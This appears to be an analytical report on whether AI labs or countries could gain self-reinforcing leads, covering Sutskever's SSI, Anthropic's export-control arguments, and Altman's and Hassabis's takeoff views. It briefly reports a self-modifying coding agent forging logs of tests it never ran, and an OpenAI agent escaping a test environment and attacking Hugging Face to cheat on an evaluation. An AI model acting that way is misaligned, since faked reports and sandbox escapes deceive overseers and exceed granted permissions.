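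Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. He also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the larger labs spread their research over more kinds of work.

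His answer is more plausible than it looks from the totals alone. If a lab divided $5.5 billion a year equally among ten lines of research, each would get $550 million. With $3 billion, SSI could have matched that on a single line for more than five years, ignoring salaries. But SSI would have to pick the right line, while the larger lab would need only one of its ten to succeed.

He also conceded that compute helps a lot in building the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. In July 2026 he said in the announcement by Nvidia (2026) that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits what he told Patel, since the idea comes first and the big computer later. It also means that SSI is entering the stage where its rivals' money matters more. The transformer is an awkward precedent for SSI, because Google's researchers invented it and OpenAI then built the GPT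 models on it.

### Second thoughts about the straight shot

Sutskever said "Maybe" when asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world".

The second reason, he said, was that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine AI much more powerful than what they see every day, and that reading an essay about a powerful AI is no substitute for watching one work. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, the companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors would collaborate on it, and governments and the public would want to act.

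He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. The superintelligence he has in mind would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns quickly, so deploying it would involve a period of trial and error as it learned different jobs.

A year later SSI had still shown the public nothing. Sutskever gave the interview in November 2025, and SSI's behaviour has not visibly changed since. FutureSearch misdates the interview to July 2026, the month of the Nvidia deal, and treats it as a recent softening.

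His timeline makes the lack of revenue a bigger problem. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. Spread over 20 years, $8 billion is $400 million a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on experiments in 2025. Spread over five years, it is a much more competitive $1.6 billion a year.

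Five months before the interview, he had given a shorter timeline. In June 2025 he told graduates at the University of Toronto that AI would do everything people can do in three, five or maybe ten years, according to The Decoder. The rate of progress would then become "really extremely fast for some time at least". The two forecasts may describe slightly different systems, but both are compatible with a long wait followed by a rapid takeoff.

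### One winner or several

Sutskever therefore seems to accept that AI will greatly speed up progress. Patel pressed him on whether the first company would keep the benefit, with an argument that doesn't depend on automated research. He imagined one company building a model that learns on the job as well as a person does, and putting copies to work in every occupation. Unlike people, the copies might be able to merge what they had learned. The combined model would be superintelligent in practice, and the company that started first would have the most experience to combine.

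Sutskever expected competition to prevent this. In the past, he said, one company produced an advance, the others "scrambled" to produce something similar, and prices fell. He also thought companies would specialise. If one had used huge amounts of compute and experience to become superb at litigation, a competitor would rather master something else than repeat that learning. Patel replied that this works only if several companies get the learner at about the same time, since a company that had it alone could start on every job at once. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but had a "strong intuition" that things would not go that way.

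His record in AI gives the intuition some weight, but he did not rebut the argument. Whether companies specialise depends largely on how much compute it takes to master a field and how soon rivals can build a similar learner. If each field takes so much compute that the first company can master only a few before rivals build their own, specialisation is likely. If compute is plentiful or rivals take years, the first company could fill most of the niches.

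Patel also asked about a popular idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a million copies of Sutskever on a server quickly invent superintelligence. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from each other. Diminishing returns would slow the leader but wouldn't necessarily help anyone catch up.

He did think scale could matter a great deal at the end. An AI running on a continent-sized cluster "could be really powerful", and he said it would help to somehow cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs a year later to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. A cap that everyone obeyed would also stop a capability gap from growing indefinitely,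 because followers could catch up while the leader waited at the cap.

In the interview Sutskever called SSI "an attempt to be a voice and a participant", and hoped that the "first N" very powerful systems would care about sentient life. He did not predict that SSI would be first. Patel, not Sutskever, described SSI's plan as being at the frontier when superhuman AI arrives. Globes cited unnamed experts who believed that SSI had solved the problem of letting a model keep learning after training, which might reduce the advantage of scale. FutureSearch considers SSI the most credible challenger to the frontier labs among the new start-ups, and expects it to reach a frontier-class model around June 2030. These are guesses about a company that has published nothing, and investors such as Baker profit if people believe them.

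### Automated research and a small, secretive lab

If AI systems take over much of AI research, a lab without a leading coding model will be at a disadvantage, because the leaders can use their best models before anyone else can buy them. Suppose an unreleased model makes the leader's research three times as fast as unaided human research, while the best model on sale makes SSI's twice as fast. If both labs have nine years of unaided work left, the leader finishes in three years and SSI in four and a half. SSI finishes first only if its approach needs less than six years of unaided work, two-thirds of what the leader's approach needs. If the leader's speed advantage keeps growing, SSI's approach has to need even less work.

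Buying access to rivals' models is still worthwhile for a lab with more ideas than people to test them. A team of fifty that knows what it wants to test could gain a lot from agents that write the code and run the experiments. But those experiments need chips, so SSI's smaller supply of compute becomes more of a constraint when agents make labour plentiful. SSI would also have to send parts of its secret work to a competitor's servers, and the competitor could restrict how rivals use its models.

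The larger labs might overlook SSI's approach even with millions of automated researchers, because similar models may search for ideas in similar places. Sutskever thinks models from different companies are so alike because they are pre-trained on the same data. But he also said that later training was starting to make them differ, and that agents told to compete would have a reason to try different approaches. So a lab that wanted more varied automated researchers could probably get them.

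SSI's secrecy protects it better than its size does. It has published no papers for rivals to reimplement and offers no model for them to study. SSI therefore resembles Hanson's imaginary UberTool more than OpenAI or Anthropic do, which exposes it to his objection that a closed team misses the many small insights of a larger community. The secrecy also isn't complete. Nvidia, which sells chips to SSI's competitors, got what it called "rare access" to SSI's research before investing. Globes lists Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among the investors.

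Competitors would learn more from any release. Sutskever told Patel that when one company succeeds, the others won't know how, but they will know "that something different is possible, and that is information". If SSI releases its AI gradually, as he now prefers, its competitors will get that information while SSI's system is still learning.

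## Anthropic since October 2024: a US lead as a matter of national security

Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to arrive at about the same time. Dario Amodei has written much more about which country will reach powerful AI first. Since October 2024, he and his company, Anthropic, have argued that the United States and its allies should reach it well before China, and that their lead might then last. Most of Amodei's descriptions of a self-reinforcing lead come from this argument. They are about national leads, and he usually offers them as reasons to keep advanced chips out of China.

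### The coalition plan of October 2024

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the good that AI could do, such as fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. It also contains a plan for achieving this safely, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

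The coalition would use its lead in military power as a stick and offer, as a carrot, a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. If the strategy worked, he wrote, democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage".

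He used almost the same words three months later but gave a different reason. In the 2024 sentence, democracies have the economic and military strength to stop autocracies from undermining or conquering them. He doesn't mention AI improving AI in that sentence, and the advantage could last even if AI never did any research.

North (2025), who published extracts from the essay with his replies, doubted that better AI would give democracies this much power. He argued that hostile states could do great damage with primitive AI, just as a "dirty" bomb in a suitcase could do almost as much harm as an intercontinental missile. He also thought Atoms for Peace had been a "damp squib", since the nuclear stand-off remained.

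### The January 2025 argument, step by step

In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", Amodei was answering people who thought DeepSeek's cheap, capable models showed that the controls had failed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Spending more on training gives smoothly better models. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.
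2. Labs keep finding compute multipliers, improvements that give the same quality for less compute. Many are worth about 1.2 times, some about 2 times, and a very few about 10 times. His guess of a fourfold yearly fall in costs is well above his team's 2020 estimate of about 1.68 times, which left out hardware.
3. Companies spend the savings on smarter models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips.
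4. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It is "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".
5. Several American companies will "definitely" have enough chips. China will have enough only if export controls fail to stop it.
6. If China gets the chips, the world will be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. If it doesn't, the world will be unipolar, "at least temporarily".
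7. AI systems can "eventually" help make smarter AI systems, so the temporary lead could become a durable one.

Amodei is much less sure of the last step than of the others. He hedges it with "at least the possibility", calls it "unclear" whether the unipolar world would last, and says the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. Steps 1 to 6 don't depend on automated research. Someone could accept all six, support the export controls, and still expect China to catch up a few years later.

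His main evidence was that DeepSeek's results were not unusual for the resources it had. According to press reports, it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. DeepSeek's low training cost was also roughly what he would have expected. If costs fall fourfold a year and DeepSeek-V3 was behind the American models of a year earlier by a factor of two on the scaling curve, it should have cost about an eighth as much to train as they did.

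He dismissed smuggling as a way to get millions of chips. A buyer can hide $1 billion of economic activity, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. That seems right about smuggling physical chips, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, as Anthropic later pointed out.

### "A runaway advantage"

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei was much more definite about AI doing AI research. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

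Amodei considered the objection that if a country used AI to build drone armies, hack computers and spread propaganda, perhaps others could build defences. He replied that only comparably powerful AI could provide them, so safety depended on a balance of power in AI. He said the loop threatened that balance because it created "a risk of a runaway advantage" in which the leader "may be able to increase their lead". He wanted to make sure that no authoritarian country got to the loop first.

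This passage comes close to the full claim of a self-reinforcing lead, although Amodei presents it as a risk and hedges it with "may". It is about countries, but the mechanism could work just as well for a company. Amodei lists AI companies fourth among those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres.

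Amodei also argues in the essay that nobody can stop AI, because if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". That is hard to reconcile with a runaway advantage. The two claims could both be true if companies stay close together until the loop closes and the gap between them then widens. But he doesn't say why a rival that was nearly as fast before that point couldn't close its own loop a few months later.

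For countries, Amodei's case for a lasting lead rests on chips. He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. He concedes in a footnote that export controls can't hold China back for more than a few years, because it will eventually build its own chips. A lasting US lead therefore depends on AI starting to build better AI while China is still short of chips. That process could then sustain the lead after the controls stop working. If it doesn't start for another fifteen years, the delay from the controls will already be over.

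### Davos: a race between two people

At Davos the same month, Amodei and Demis Hassabis discussed AGI on stage. According to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, Amodei said that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as chips, their manufacture and the time it takes to train a model. He said he could easily see the loop taking a few years to close, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

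These bottlenecks slow the leader down, but they also help a country that already has most of the chips. If AI makes research labour abundant for everyone, chips become scarcer relative to ideas about how to use them. A Chinese lab with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

In the same conversation, Amodei said he was not slowing down because China was building the same technology and an agreement with it would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling China chips, the race would be only between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out.

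This makes the remaining problem look easier than it is. In February 2025 Amodei had told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier. All of them would have to keep an agreement, and a self-reinforcing lead would make each more reluctant to do so. The leader would give up an advantage that might otherwise last, and the others would fear that a lab secretly breaking the agreement could pull permanently ahead.

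His January essay is more realistic on this point. In it, he says that chip controls would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, and that "a common legal framework" could handle the race between their companies. Without that framework, each company would have an incentive to use the buffer to get ahead of the others.

### "The other side is always catching up"

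A few weeks later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a data centre. Amodei answered that the balance might be unstable, because the two sides would be much more likely to fight if each thought it had a 90% chance of winning. He also said an authoritarian government could use AI to repress its people in a way that would be very hard to reverse.

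He nevertheless expected AI to spread to everyone eventually. He wanted democracies to have "the stronger hand" when countries negotiated the rules for a world with powerful AI. He thought there would be one or a few critical moments, or a critical window, when AI gave whoever got there first a large national security advantage. For example, one side might be able to break into every computer system until the other built an equivalent defence. Even then he did not want the leader to take complete control, partly because "the other side is always catching up".

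Patel was sceptical about critical moments. Three years earlier he had questioned Amodei on the assumption that one was two or three years away, but AI had just kept improving and gaining users. Amodei replied that capabilities could rise smoothly and still pass points that mattered far more than others, and that countries would reach those points at different times.

In this version, a lead only has to exist at the right moment, and doesn't have to grow or even last very long. Anthropic soon had an example in Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it gave to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic later wrote that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.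 In either case, a few months' lead could matter a great deal, even if the follower then caught up.

### Anthropic's paper on 2028

Anthropic has made the same case as a company. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, it said that democratic societies had to lead in AI and that governing the chip supply chain deserved much more attention. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

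Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, has the clearest statement of how a lead would reinforce itself. It argues that labs with more chips can run more experiments, and so find more ways to use their chips efficiently. As AI takes over more of the research, "that loop will tighten further". The paper therefore concludes, without Amodei's earlier qualifier "at least the possibility", that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

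Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the scenario it prefers, China doesn't get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, and the lead is still growing. It also says the competition has no finish line where one side conclusively wins.

The paper uses the phrase "self-reinforcing cycle" for a political process, in which a commanding lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, more partners mean a larger market for American AI, and talented researchers keep moving to wherever the frontier is. This resembles the coalition Amodei described in 2024, and neither requires AI to do research.

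### How a chip gap becomes a time lag

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. According to the paper, China has abundant, cheap energy but not enough domestic compute to compete.

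Amodei's guess that costs fall fourfold a year gives a rough way to turn these ratios into time. Suppose both sides learn of every improvement at once and the follower's stock of chips stays the same. The follower can then match the leader's current model once methods have improved enough to make up for the missing chips:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(4)

| Comparison | Compute gap | Implied lag |
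|---|---|---|
| Major American labs and DeepSeek, January 2025 (Amodei's guess) | 2 to 3 times | 6 to 10 months |
| United States and China with tighter controls (study cited by Anthropic) | 11 times | 21 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 (analysis cited by Anthropic) | 25 times | 28 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2027 (same analysis) | 50 times | 34 months |

The rows measure different things, and a follower whose chip supply was growing would catch up sooner. Still, the lag in the top row is close to the seven to ten months by which Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3 trailed American models, and the lag for a gap of 11 times falls within Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. So it seems that ordinary progress and a large enough chip gap could produce the lead Anthropic is aiming for, without a runaway loop.

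If the chip gap stays the same, the lag grows only if the leader finds improvements faster than the follower and keeps them to itself. If the leader's methods improved fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, an 11-fold gap in effective compute would grow to about 26-fold in three years. Anthropic gives a plausible reason to expect such a difference, which is that discoveries require experiments and experiments require chips. But the paper doesn't estimate the size of the difference, which matters more than anything else in the argument. If ten times the experiments only slightly increased the number of useful discoveries, or if the discoveries soon leaked, the lead would barely compound.

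### Why Chinese labs have stayed close

One objection is that Chinese labs haven't fallen nearly as far behind as most of those ratios imply. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which is much shorter.

Anthropic blames two kinds of leak: Chinese labs get restricted American chips, and they copy American models. On chips, Anthropic notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Current controls don't prevent this because they cover chip sales, not access over the internet.

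Copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and that they also use those models as tools for their own AI research. This is a serious problem for the idea that a lab keeps the benefits of its research AI. If the lab sells the AI, it also speeds up its customers' research, including that of customers who lied about who they are.

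The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Anthropic can blame leaks when China is several months behind, and it predicts a long lead only if the leaks stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in penalties for distillation, which would protect it from cheaper competitors. It could be right about both leaks and still underestimate how much Chinese researchers, whom its paper calls "world-class", would discover on their own.

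Keeping a national lead would also mean closing channels that are useful for business. A lab that sells a model to millions of people can't easily tell which customers are collecting the model's answers for a rival. The surest way to stop rivals from copying its best model is to keep the model internal, which means giving up the revenue from selling it.

### Scarcity and Chinese innovation

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. It was published only days after DeepSeek became famous, when it was too early to settle the question.

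Amodei answered that American labs would soon apply the same methods to many more chips. If DeepSeek publishes a 2x compute multiplier, everyone's chips become twice as useful and the ratio between the two countries doesn't change. But if DeepSeek keeps it secret, that ratio halves until someone else finds the multiplier. Anthropic notes in its paper that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves, so Amodei's answer may become weaker.

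The controls could also push China to make better chips of its own. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government launched its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls began and would have spent the money anyway. China still can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, or make high-bandwidth memory at scale. According to RAND, some of Huawei's earlier supply came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for Huawei in violation of the controls. RAND added that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's.

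Controls also take time to have their full effect. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* notes that a chip generation takes two to three years to develop and ship. Chinese companies could get by on older or stockpiled chips for a while, but would fall further behind as those chips aged. The paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on chip shipments were.

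The comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans fits this account better than the idea that controls have helped China, since Huawei falls further behind in 2027 under those plans. But it covers only one Chinese manufacturer and compares plans rather than finished chips. It can't show how much American compute Chinese labs were renting abroad, or what they would have built without the controls.

### Why a rival might not wait

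Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a lead could become permanent, a rival would have a strong reason to prevent it. They argued that a government that saw another state bidding for lasting AI dominance would probably sabotage the project, starting with hacking and perhaps going as far as physical attacks.

Amodei's descriptions of the stakes make this more likely, because a Chinese official who believed them would conclude that waiting was dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In his January essay, he also doubted that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI, which might find ways to detect and strike submarines or deceive the people who operate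 the weapons.

A follower that is always catching up can wait, but if the leader is pulling away, every month of waiting leaves the follower weaker. Better evidence for a runaway advantage therefore strengthens the case for attacking early.

Anthropic's paper says that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the dangerous period is before then, when a rival can see it coming and still has time to act. Amodei's warning to Patel about two sides that both expect to win also applies here. His best answer is probably the incentive he offers for cooperation. He wants China to have the medical and economic benefits of AI, and hopes that the whole world will eventually join the coalition. For this to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a coalition with a decisive military advantage would keep its promises.

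Tegmark thinks the strategy is against America's own interests, whatever one thinks of China. He says that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines", because neither side will be able to control what it builds. He would rather build AI as a tool that people can control. Amodei also worries about losing control, but sees a large lead as a way to gain time for safety. They disagree partly about whether American companies would use that time to be careful. So far, the pressure on those companies to hurry has come mostly from competition with each other.

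### What happened to Anthropic in June 2026

A secure American lead doesn't guarantee an American company anything. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complied by blocking everyone's access to the two models.

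*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that the government had stepped up its oversight of new models amid fears that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lawyers at Greenberg Traurig had called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

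A month earlier, Anthropic had asked the government to do more to keep China away from American models. In his essay that June, Amodei also called for giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but only for four risks and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A government that takes the national security argument seriously may not accept those limits, because its reason to worry about who buys Nvidia's chips also applies to who uses Anthropic's models.

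Interruptions like this would set a lab back much further if AI progress sped up. Suppose an order stopped a lab's research completely for 19 days, the time from the directive to the return of Fable 5. If capability doubled every four months, its rivals would gain about 11% on it. If capability doubled every month, they would gain about 54%. The June order didn't go that far, since it left Anthropic's American researchers free to use the models, but it did apply to foreign staff. A lab that relied on its newest model to build the next one would suffer most from losing access to it. Other American labs would be most likely to benefit, since the order did not cover their models.

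## OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 to mid-2026: fast research, gradual change

Amodei usually describes a lasting lead as one that a country could hold over another. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis talk more about pace. Both say that AI is speeding up AI research and expect the rest of the world to change more slowly than the technology. Altman says little about whether OpenAI would keep the benefit of faster research. Hassabis called the question open in 2025, and by spring 2026 he thought a few leading labs were starting to pull away.

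### Altman's first remarks on a faster takeoff

In 2024 Altman told 20VC podcast host Harry Stebbings that AGI would "whoosh by" within about five years, according to Windows Central. He seemed to imagine people passing this milestone without much disruption.

In his best-known remark about takeoff, Altman said on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast *ReThinking*, in an episode dated 6 January 2025, that a fast takeoff now seemed more possible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. This was a significant change, because in February 2023 he had written that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. But by "fast" he meant a small number of years rather than a decade, which is still slow if a fast takeoff is defined as one that lasts days to months.

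He also told Grant that the whole economy would "eventually" transform (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*). He expected people to find new jobs, as they had after earlier technologies.

A month later, in a blog post called "Three Observations", Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, a lab with ten times its rival's resources is the same distance ahead in intelligence whether the rival spends $1 billion or $100 billion. That lead could still become more valuable as both labs spend more, because Altman thought each further step in intelligence was worth far more than the last.

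He also estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 with today's best model would cost $1 in three years, so a lead earns money only while the leader keeps improving its models. He compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that "seeps into almost every corner of the economy". That comparison doesn't imply a single lasting winner, since Bell Labs invented the transistor and many other companies made fortunes from it.

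In 2025 the analyst Ben Thompson asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model. Altman chose the website, so the lasting advantage he had in mind came from customers. If he had expected the best model to keep building better ones that nobody could match, he would more naturally have chosen the model.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June 2025, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. In discussions of AI, the singularity is the time when machines overtake people and progress becomes very hard to predict. Altman thought humanity was close to building superintelligence and had already done the least likely part of the work, which was reaching the scientific insights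 behind models such as GPT-4 and o3.

He was using "takeoff" loosely to mean that researchers had begun to use AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He did not mean that AGI had arrived and was turning into superintelligence. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp.

As evidence, Altman cited scientists' reports that they were two or three times more productive with AI. He then imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the normal speed, far beyond the gains the scientists reported. At 120 times the normal speed, a three-month head start would be worth thirty years of research at the old pace. A rival that reached the same speed three months later would still be only three months behind, but Altman did not discuss how long rivals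 would take to reach it.

Kahn pointed to an experiment that had gone a little beyond the early stage. Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, and a team at the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round the agent reads the logs of its last test, proposes one change to itself, makes the change and takes the test again. The system keeps every version that can still attempt the test, even one that scores worse than its parent, so later rounds can build on versions that first looked unpromising. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-Bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20% to 50%.

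The agent improved the program around a language model without changing the model itself. Its changes still helped when the researchers switched to a different model, so a competitor who learned of them could use them too. The agent also forged logs of tests it had not run. The researchers had to check its work to catch this, but it was easy to catch because they could see every change the agent made.

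Altman described other loops outside the research. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. He also thought that robots able to build other robots, and in some sense data centres able to build other data centres, weren't far off. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

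These loops run at different speeds. If each robot could build one more every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years. That would transform the world economy, but it would also give a rival lab a decade to copy the leader's ideas. The loops also don't all favour the same company. Revenue helps whichever lab has the most paying customers. Robots would help manufacturers and the owners of land, minerals and energy, and the lab with the best model might own none of these.

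Altman expected daily life to change slowly, mainly because people adapt. They stop being amazed that AI can write a good paragraph and start wondering when it will write a good novel. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear, but society would probably work out a new social contract gradually. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, but he thought the decade would be wildly different in other ways. He suggested that AI might solve high-energy physics one year and people might begin colonising space the next.

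Altman also argued that exponential progress looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, although "it's one smooth curve". This is true of a curve that doubles at a fixed pace, which looks the same from every point. But he expected AI to speed up research, which would shorten the doublings. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into eight months. That curve would also be smooth, but it would not feel gentle to people living through it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected more broadly that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

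Altman did not claim a lasting lead for OpenAI in the essay. He wrote that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" was building "a brain for the world". He thought the best path might be to solve alignment, meaning to make AI reliably pursue what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". That recommendation would be hard to follow if the first company to automate research pulled away from everyone else. He didn't say what OpenAI would do if it were that company.

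### Dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

An intern needs a supervisor, so the 2026 goal fits the larval stage, in which people choose the problems. The 2028 goal comes much closer to a closed loop. Both goals are about what OpenAI will be able to do, and a rival could reach the same point in the same month. Only the number of chips suggests an advantage, because a competitor who learned exactly how the intern worked would still need enough hardware to run it at that scale. The deadline for the first goal has now passed, and OpenAI's own measurements from that summer are the best evidence on whether the company met it.

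At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that early superintelligence could arrive by 2028 (Deepali, 2026, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*). He said that by the end of 2028 data centres might contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than people did, but that he could be wrong. If OpenAI met its October goal of building an automated researcher in March 2028 and early superintelligence followed by December, nine months would separate them. That would be a fast takeoff by almost any definition, and much quicker than the few years Altman had described to Grant.

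The same week, in an interview at Express Adda, an Indian event, he also said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called this stressful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said technology OpenAI was already using internally had sped up its work so much that AGI was "pretty close". He hinted that OpenAI had better models than those it had released.

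This is the nearest Altman came to describing a private advantage, since OpenAI could use such models in its own research before any customer could. But according to the website Stellar Moments, he attributed the fear that the world was unprepared to the plural "the inside view at the companies", and did not say that OpenAI's internal models were further ahead than anyone else's. He also argued that AI systems could already do new research independently and that people had got used to it, much as he had predicted in "The Gentle Singularity".

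In July 2026, Sam Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, did not think the incident proved Altman's point, because the agent was still trying to finish a task that people had given it and OpenAI could still shut it down.

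The incident is also poor evidence about leads, since breaking out of a test does not show that an agent can make AI research faster. Elon Musk, who has been in a bitter legal dispute with Altman, posted "We are in the Singularity" around the same time. The two could agree because the statement is about how far AI has come, not which company is winning.

### Hassabis on a chasm within days

In June 2025, WIRED's Steven Levy asked Hassabis about the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that whoever reached AGI first would use it to pull further ahead. Hassabis called whether this would happen "an unknown". He said that in a hard takeoff, AGI would become extremely fast at programming its own successors, and a slight lead could turn into a chasm within days. Schmidt was worried about China, but Hassabis's answer would apply equally to companies.

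Progress would have to be extremely fast for this to happen. A lab that is one week ahead has a system about 4% more capable than its rival's if capability doubles every four months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every day.

Hassabis's own description of AI research makes such speeds hard to imagine with current methods. He told Stebbings in April 2026 that labs spend months training a system, according to the transcript on Versolexis. He also said researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, because otherwise it may not work in the main model. To improve within days, an AGI would have to avoid both delays, perhaps by rewriting the software around a finished model, as Clune's agent did. It would then need to find enough such improvements to produce a chasm.

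Hassabis told WIRED that he guessed the shift would be more incremental, and that digital intelligence might need another decade or more to affect much of the physical world. This doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead, because one lab could pull far ahead of the others in a month and still wait years to build factories or cure diseases with its system.

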